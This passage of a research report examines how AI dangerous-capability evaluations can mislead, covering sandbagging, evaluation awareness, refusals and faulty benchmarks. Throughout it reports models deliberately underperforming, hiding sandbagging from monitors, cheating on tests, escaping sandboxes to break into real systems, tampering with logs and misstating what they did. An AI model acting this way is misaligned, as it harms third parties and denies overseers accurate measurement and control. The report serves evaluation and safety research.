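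This escape would work less well for hiding a dangerous capability, because correct answers during training would reveal it, at least on tasks where testers can check the answers. It is more useful for withholding effort on work that nobody can easily check, such as safety research, which was the main concern of Ryd and colleagues.

### Would the same methods work on sandbagging that arises by itself?

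If a method fails to recover an ability from a model built to hide it, that is strong evidence against the method. Testers who cannot recover an ability they know is there should not rely on the same method to rule out hidden abilities in other models. Success is weaker evidence for the method, because the ability may have been easy to recover. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* against earlier model organisms, most of which reveal what they hide after a little further training.

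Finke and colleagues built a tougher sandbagging model from a 35-billion-parameter model that looks for security flaws in code. The sandbagger reports flaws that a weaker model would also find and withholds those that the weaker model would miss, so an overseer with only the weaker model has little reason for suspicion. The original model found about 71% of the hard flaws in the test set, and the weaker one about 8%. The researchers trained the sandbagger to resist some of the methods that testers would use on it. It withstood ten rounds of questioning by another model and fine-tuning on unrelated text, but it only partly resisted training in general. They do not expect it to withstand every new method, but it shows that a little extra training worked on earlier models partly because of how those models were made.

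Sandbagging that nobody built in could be harder to remove. A locked model follows one simple rule, whereas a model with its own reasons to underperform might adapt to each attempt to elicit its full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their models were specifically trained in the skill they were hiding, so good answers may have been easier to draw out than they would be from an ordinary model.

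*An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* reports that its recovery methods worked on a model instructed to sandbag by making it worse at following its system prompt in general, rather than by making it averse to sandbagging. The model in the study by Ryd and colleagues also sandbagged on instruction, so that study's high recovery figures might not carry over to a model that sandbags without being told to.

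Other differences could make the problem easier, because a model that has to work out for itself when to underperform may write out that reasoning or underperform inconsistently. In one experiment described in *Lessons from a Chimp*, researchers gave a model a motive to underperform without telling it to do so. They gave it the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

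Jang and colleagues found that leading models, given enough information about their training, sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back. The main obstacle to their doing so was a lack of inclination to act on such plans, rather than an inability to make them. Developers reviewing transcripts have also seen possible signs of unprompted sandbagging.

Researchers cannot yet tell from these cases whether the remedies would work, because measuring recovery requires knowing how well the model would have done if it had not held back. They know this for a model built to hide its abilities because they have the password that unlocks them. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models on correct examples of the task they are testing, which can remove sandbagging without first having to prove it was there.

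## Transcripts of real evaluations: cheating, refusals and faulty tests

Testers of an ordinary model do not know what it could have scored, but they can read the transcripts of its attempts. They may find that the model passed a task by copying the answer, or failed one because it refused or the test was faulty.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, on a set of software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained hidden material that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

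| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

To estimate a model's horizon, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a skilled person needs for the task, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A strong model solves most of the short tasks, so its horizon depends largely on the long ones. In the version of the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 of 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, so a few doubtful runs can change the estimate a lot.

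Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if the model cheated on tasks it could have completed honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. It also produces a time horizon of almost seven working weeks, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Leaving out the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the remaining runs set almost no upper limit.

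The confidence intervals do not capture this problem, because each is calculated as if one treatment were correct. The interval for the standard method ends at 40 hours, well below the 71-hour estimate, even though it is wide by METR's standards. Its upper end is 3.5 times the standard method's own estimate, while METR (2026) gives the usual error as a factor of about two in each direction.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it relied partly on OpenAI's own figures, which an outside evaluation should ideally be able to check.

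OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating alone therefore does not show that scores have become more trustworthy.

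### How often models try to cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines five models on cyber tasks in which the model must find a hidden flag. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack and how. AISI counts any action that breaks these rules as cheating, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. None of the prompts encouraged cheating.

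A second AI model read the full record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases people had found by hand. Because it can still miss attempts, AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

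| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 independent runs, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's rate would be about three percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thinks the details of training matter more.

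Common ways of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert.

These rates count attempts to cheat, not inflated scores. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published figures. This review takes time, and reviewers can miss a method they do not recognise as cheating.

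Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. When AISI asked models about runs in which they had tried to cheat, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

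Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a benchmark is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the setting. This is their reply to the objection that cheating should count as success because real attackers don't follow rules either. A model that finds a published answer has shown little about how it would do against a target whose answer nobody has published, but one that breaks into the test's own server has shown real hacking skill, even though it did not solve the task. Testers who record both as plain failures lose the evidence of a dangerous capability that the break-in provides.

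### When agents under test attack real systems

Some attempts to cheat have reached systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI models working on ExploitGym got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI had run the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, to estimate the models' maximum ability (OpenAI, 2026).

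OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies the models' attempts to look up answers and their persistence on tasks that seemed impossible as main causes of the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the set, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Tasks that a model cannot solve may therefore encourage cheating as well as lower the score. OpenAI also found that a model's propensity to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than 100-fold when the model used ChatGPT's normal scaffold and system prompt.

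Two other organisations found incidents in their own tests that month. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

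AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters so that the agents could do what a capable human attacker could. These choices had been common practice. Restricting access may cause a test to understate what an attacker could achieve, but open access may let a capable agent harm someone outside the test. Open access can also distort the score, because along with the tools an attacker would use, it provides answers that a real attacker would not have.

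OpenAI tested Astra on a version of ExploitGym that runs offline and does not let the model install software while it works. This limits cheating and escape, but a real attacker would not face these restrictions.

Testers can also stop a run while it is in progress. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's action and ends the task if the model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. Testers must then decide how to score the interrupted run, a choice similar to the one METR faced with Sol.

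The investigations also revealed limits to what transcripts can show. Anthropic first said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as their written reasoning often stated. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too strong after rerunning parts of the most serious transcript, from the model Claude Mythos 5, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more risk of real harm but continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous.

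Anthropic's first search had also missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But Anthropic's tests showed that its new monitors, which review a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also classified the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

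Agents may interfere with the records themselves. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs to get their cheating accepted.

### Refusals that look like inability

Testers also have to choose how to count refusals. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions covering all five stages of creating a biological threat. The company wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, and never published them, so they are unlikely to be in Astra's training data. The indicative threshold is 80%, which is what the experts' most common answers scored.

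Astra scored 63.3%, or 38 correct answers. Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct raises its score to 90%, or 54 answers. Astra therefore withheld full answers to about 16 questions for safety reasons and got only about six wrong, so its score depends on what one assumes about those 16.

| Assumption about the 16 unanswered questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
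| The model would get all of them wrong | 38 of 60 | 63.3% |
| It would do no better than random guessing | 42 of 60 | 70.0% |
| It would do as well as on the questions it answered | about 52 of 60 | 86.4% |
| It would get all of them right | 54 of 60 | 90.0% |

Astra would need to get 10 of the 16 unanswered questions right to reach the threshold. It answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, so this seems likely unless the unanswered questions were much harder. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give Astra 86.4% on this test.

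OpenAI's method works well for showing that a model is below a threshold. On the test of errors in published protocols, Astra remained below the threshold even when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, so refusals cannot explain that result.

The same method works poorly for comparing models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused notably more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training, not greater ability.

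Running a helpful-only model avoids much of this guesswork, although the extra training can change the model's abilities in other ways. On the SHP2 protein test, for example, Astra's helpful-only version scored slightly lower than the ordinary one.

Refusals are harder to count when a model works as an agent. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, in which the model openly declines, from soft refusals, in which it stops working on the task without explanation. An automatic grader records both as failures. A soft refusal can look like a lack of ability, so testers may need to read the whole transcript, and even then it may be unclear why the model stopped.

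### Broken tasks and scoring errors

A faulty test can also mark a correct answer wrong. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from published evaluations. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of answers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. Tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%.

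Testers need the transcript to tell whether a model failed because it misused a working tool or because the tool was broken or missing, since the score is the same in both cases. Repeated misuse of a working tool may show a real weakness, but testers can learn little from a failure caused by a broken or missing tool about what the model could do for an attacker with a better scaffold.

Kirgis and colleagues also checked a whole benchmark, τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Its faults could occur in any agent test, though it does not measure a dangerous capability. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse. AI graders then judged from the transcripts whether the recorded failures should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

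Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty:

- Nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the airline policy given to the agent.
- Eight had ambiguous instructions.
- Eight had errors in the database or the grading.

The researchers scored 13 models by the share of tasks they would solve five times in a row. Removing the 25 faulty tasks from the 50-task benchmark raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. Both averages amount to about ten tasks, so the models had passed almost none of the faulty ones, and half of the benchmark had been adding failures without measuring ability.

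A fault of this kind can make a threshold unreachable. If a quarter of the tasks in a test are impossible, no model can score above 75%, so a threshold of 80% would never take effect. OpenAI found a ceiling like this in SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in the software that browsers use to run JavaScript. The public grader could not accurately trace each flaw to its source, so it marked some correct answers wrong. OpenAI added an agent that examines how the model reached its answer. A separate test of AI research ability also included problems that no model could solve under the test conditions.

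Careful evaluators make such mistakes too. When METR updated its time-horizon tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 and revised another 53. Usually, these tasks had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were easy to cheat on.

Faults that lower scores may be easier to overlook than cheating, because testers expect failures on hard tasks but become suspicious when a score is unexpectedly high.

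### Leaked and remembered answers

Tests can also reveal information about the answers by accident. In OpenAI's protein test, the label "single_true" revealed that only one of the five candidates was correct. Without this clue, any number of the candidates could be correct, which gives 31 possible answers if we exclude the answer that none of them binds. A random guess would then be right about 3% of the time. With the clue, a model with no knowledge of proteins could guess correctly 20% of the time, which is two-thirds of the indicative threshold of 30%.

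The leak did not inflate the final result, because the released version of Astra scored 0.0%. But that score is also hard to interpret, since choosing one candidate at random would have scored higher. It may reflect how the model approached the question as much as what it knew about proteins. OpenAI retired the test, partly because of the leak.

A model may also remember answers from its training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore suspects that contamination inflated the score.

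To check, OpenAI built another set from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Memory may have helped Astra reach 100%, but it does not account for Astra's ability to attack this kind of software.

### Searching transcripts for sandbagging

Anthropic has also used transcripts to look for sandbagging in its dangerous-capability evaluations. For Claude Opus 4.6, it randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from the final model, two partly trained versions and a helpful-only version. Another Claude model graded each one for refusals, deliberate mistakes, unhelpfulness or signs that the model had considered these. A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses for every transcript that raised concern and found no explicit sandbagging.

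Because a model could underperform without saying so, Anthropic also looked for tasks on which scores had clearly fallen during training. It found eight among about 200. Refusals explained the drop on three, and the helpful-only version of the model scored highly on all three. Two others were AI research tasks that were nearly saturated and prone to cheating, and one reflected a quirk in how the model handled shorter contexts. Anthropic did not fully understand the remaining two, though a brief investigation pointed to harmless variation. This check would miss a model that sandbagged at a constant rate throughout training.

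*Sandbagging*, a summary of Anthropic's later review of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar sample. The sample contained 403 transcripts from the final model on non-biological tasks and 597 from a helpful-only version on biological ones. The grader flagged 20, all from the final model on AI research tasks. Most of these involved something else, such as a refusal, conflicting instructions, or a shortcut the model declined to take.

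One was a possible case of sandbagging. The model had found the correct answers to a task and used them to produce an unfairly accurate result. It then reasoned that a near-perfect score would look suspicious and submitted a worse one. Its stated aim was to avoid suspicion of cheating, not to appear less capable. The score therefore did not measure what the model could do without cheating. Anthropic had not seen this pattern in earlier models and found it concerning.

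Other developers' models have come closer to ordinary sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrong because doing too well would bring a penalty.

The value of a review that finds no sandbagging depends on what share of cases the grader would catch. If the grader caught every case, finding none in 1,000 random transcripts would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 0.3%, by the 3/n rule. If it caught only 11% of cases, the upper limit would rise to about 2.7%.

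When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to evade detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions on which it had sandbagged. The same monitor caught nearly all of the questions on which Sol had sandbagged. On a software test, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

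These figures come from a different model and monitor, so they do not measure how well Anthropic's grader worked. Astra also hid its sandbagging from this monitor only when told to evade it, and telling it that its reasoning was monitored made little difference. Anthropic similarly thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes revealing it in writing, but accepts that its review could easily miss subtle cases.

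Sandbagging on a single important task would be especially hard to find in a random sample. Suppose an evaluation has 200 tasks with equal numbers of transcripts, and the model sandbags on only one. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would include about five from that task. A grader that catches 11% of cases would have a 56% chance of missing all five (0.89^5). Reading every transcript from the few tasks that determine a rule-out would improve the odds of detection, but would not reveal sandbagging that leaves no trace in the text.

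## Tests compared with real use

A transcript shows what a model did during a test, but not whether it would do the same in ordinary use. The model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Its behaviour can also differ when it mistakes the test for real work, because the test may not resemble the setting in which people later use the model, as *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out.

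### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model directly. In May 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, ranging from simple chats to agents with tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models at the time, were good at telling evaluations from real use, particularly when the test was about alignment.

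This method shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it does so unprompted. To find that out, researchers have a second model check the first model's written reasoning for statements that this is a test. They also look for metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied all three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The table gives the share of transcripts that each measure flagged.

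| Source of transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for exploiting flaws in grading | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (software) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
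| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 identified nearly every test, including the four capability tests at the bottom. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. It also mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests, mostly when users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. A model that underperformed whenever it suspected a test would therefore also do worse in those real conversations, which its developer might notice.

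The measure behind the zeros covers only awareness of an alignment test, so GPT-5.2 may still have recognised the capability tests. The metagaming column shows that the model often reasoned about grading on the software tests. Such reasoning could raise a capability score instead of lowering it, if the model tailors its answer to the grader.

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what it has recognised. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a model that used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it. Researchers noticed this only after extensive reading. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming (reasoning about grading or oversight) fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% at release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell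 whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing about oversight.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can use a trained probe to look for awareness of being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used probes because most of the open models it studied almost never mentioned being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos acted as if it had recognised a test but left no trace of this in its reasoning. However, a probe can react to something other than awareness, just as the deception probe in the auditing games reacted to double negatives. Outside testers often cannot use probes because they do not have the model's weights.

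### Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra

Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. Apollo had three days for the tests and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting Apollo reported and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 showed this awareness in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest setting.

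In a task simulating research into the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because Astra often recognised the tests and the testing period was short.

The test awareness that Astra put into writing cannot explain the drop unless it was far more common on this task than elsewhere. If Astra had mentioned being tested in half of the 10,000 runs and behaved perfectly in all of those, the 17 bad runs would have come from the other 5,000. That is a rate of 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. Awareness that Astra did not write down could explain the drop, but Apollo had no measure of it.

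Misbehaviour in a test is also hard to interpret if the model recognises the test. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated every response from the network, so no real system was at risk. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the rules more explicitly excluded the internet, it did so in 2 of 500.

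Astra often reasoned that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the 60 runs would be weak evidence of how it would treat real targets. But the Claude models that broke into real organisations during tests had also reasoned that their targets were simulated. AISI was still investigating how much this reasoning affected Astra's actions when OpenAI published the results.

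### The same decision in a test and at work

To measure how far a test departs from real use, researchers need real situations in which the model faces a similar decision. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' results on OpenAI's Respecting Warnings test with similar moments in anonymised records of people using Codex. In the test, an agent doing office work runs into a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and passes if it does not look for a way around it.

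All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae, a Spanish-language news site. One would expect the opposite if models behaved better when they knew they were being tested. They usually did know, since their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of real cases.

Pass rates depended more on what the models thought the test was measuring than on whether they recognized it as a test. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it passed 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, it passed only 22.8% of the time. This is probably because a model looking for planted instructions mistakes a genuine warning for one and ignores it.

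These pass rates alone do not prove that the guess caused the behaviour, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompts. Telling the models only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference to the pass rate. Describing what the evaluation measured changed the rate substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

Hsu and Arnesen could match the test and the real cases only approximately, so part of the gap may exist because the test's barriers were harder to respect than real ones. Six models are also too few to establish a general pattern.

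A test can rank models correctly even if it misjudges how often they fail in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on this test also tended to behave better in real use. In the Astra system card, Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is reasonable evidence that Astra respects warnings more often than Sol, but neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model would fail in real use.

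### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation starts from real use instead of trying to imitate it. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe it as follows:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Use another model to search the responses for misbehaviour and count each kind.
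4. After release, count the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model, and compare them with the forecast.

The last step checks the simulation's predictions directly against what happened, which most evaluations don't do. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 across several GPT-5 releases. In the 13 cases where they could compare the two methods, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7.

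The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

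These simulations also gave GPT-5.2 fewer clues that it was being tested. When asked, it labeled 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools respond to what they do. A developer cannot run an untested model on live systems to find out whether it is safe, so another model simulates the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They had a judge compare each simulated run with the real one. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the runs apart.

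OpenAI used this method to compare Astra with Sol on 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, and Sol received 73, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records.

When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so the awareness in its written reasoning does not explain the improvement. However, the judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one only 42.6% of the time, so it could still sometimes tell them apart, and a model that is good at spotting inconsistent tool responses might too.

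Deployment simulation is poorly suited to measuring dangerous capabilities. Ordinary conversations seldom include a serious attempt to cause harm, and simulating what typical users would get from a model does not show what a skilled attacker could get. The method also misses rare events. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it.

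### Experiments that change the signs of a test

Researchers can also test the effect of awareness by making a model more or less likely to recognise a test and seeing whether it behaves differently. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes testing from conversation. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved moderately more, according to a passage of Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) also describes covert harmful behaviour rising when researchers removed awareness and falling when they added it.

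This suggests that the ordinary tests made these models look better behaved than they were. The evidence is not conclusive, because suppressing a pattern of internal activity may change more than the model's recognition of a test.

Changing the prompt is simpler and does not require access to the weights. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested this on a task with a tempting shortcut by adding one sentence to the start of the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

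The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single, rather artificial task, and peralice later became less sure how to interpret it. But other observations are consistent with it. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a benchmark of such temptations, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. Yet it did cheat on a software task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap. It seemed to peralice that Fable 5.2 still lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 and had mainly become better at avoiding recognisable traps.

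This result does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that mentioning an evaluation makes no significant difference. The sentence that peralice added also said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which strongly hints at the test's purpose, and Hsu and Arnesen found that information about purpose does matter. The two studies also used different models.

Awareness of grading can also make a model behave worse. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but Anthropic could get it to help when the prompt said its work would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. Testers therefore cannot assume that awareness always makes a model look safer than it is, and they cannot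 correct for it by adding a fixed margin to the rate of misbehaviour.

### When awareness would lower a capability score

Most of this evidence concerns what models tend to do (propensity) rather than what they can do (capability). When a model ignores a shortcut because it recognises a trap, its awareness has changed its choice, but the test doesn't measure whether it could have taken the shortcut. Awareness can lower a dangerous-capability score through sandbagging only if the model also has a reason to underperform and the skill to do so consistently.

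In OpenAI's work on metagaming, the stated consequences of a test affected how much a model reasoned about being evaluated. Researchers told the model that it was taking a test and that scoring above a certain level would prevent its deployment. This reasoning increased significantly over the course of the model's capability training. It did not increase in a second version, where scoring below that level would prevent deployment. The released model, o3, deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples in the first version, up from 1.7% before its later training.

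Evaluators do not normally tell a model what will happen if it does well on a real capability test. But developers publish their policies, so a model could learn from its training data that a high score on a biology or hacking test leads to restrictions.

Sandbagging consistently is harder than it may seem, because testers run each task several times. Suppose a model solves a task in 60% of the attempts where it tries and in none where it sandbags. If it decides separately on each attempt whether to sandbag, ten attempts would give the following results.

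| Share of attempts on which it sandbags | Average score | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 10.8% | 53.5% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 6% | 46% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 6% |

Sandbagging as often as o3 did would barely affect the result, and it would not mislead a tester who counts any success as showing the ability. Even a model that sandbagged on nine attempts in ten would reveal the ability almost half the time. To hide it reliably, a model has to fail believably on nearly every attempt, across every task that depends on the same skill.

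A model that applies a fixed rule, such as always failing questions about viruses, would meet this requirement more easily than one that decides each time. Astra has underperformed without a monitor noticing, but only when OpenAI told it to. None of these cases shows a model recognising a real dangerous-capability test, finding its own reason to fail it and doing so consistently.

Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that a model could recognise a dangerous-capability test and deliberately underperform on it. The company's August 2026 risk report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also says that a model could temporarily lower its performance on these tests, either because a person told it to or by its own choice. One motive might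 be to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work inside the company. It accepts that its ways of measuring models' awareness of being tested are imperfect and plans to keep other arguments for safety alongside the tests.

Evaluation awareness can also lower a capability score without any sandbagging, by causing refusals. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* studied Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a set of safety prompts. When the model's reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the prompt as a test of its limits. If the same holds for dangerous-capability tests, a model that mistakes one for a safety test may refuse questions it could answer. Using a helpful-only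 model largely avoids this.

### What real use has revealed

Some failures have been discovered only after people began using a model. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. The company had built the model to work on its own for very long periods and given a limited number of employees access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened after they got access.

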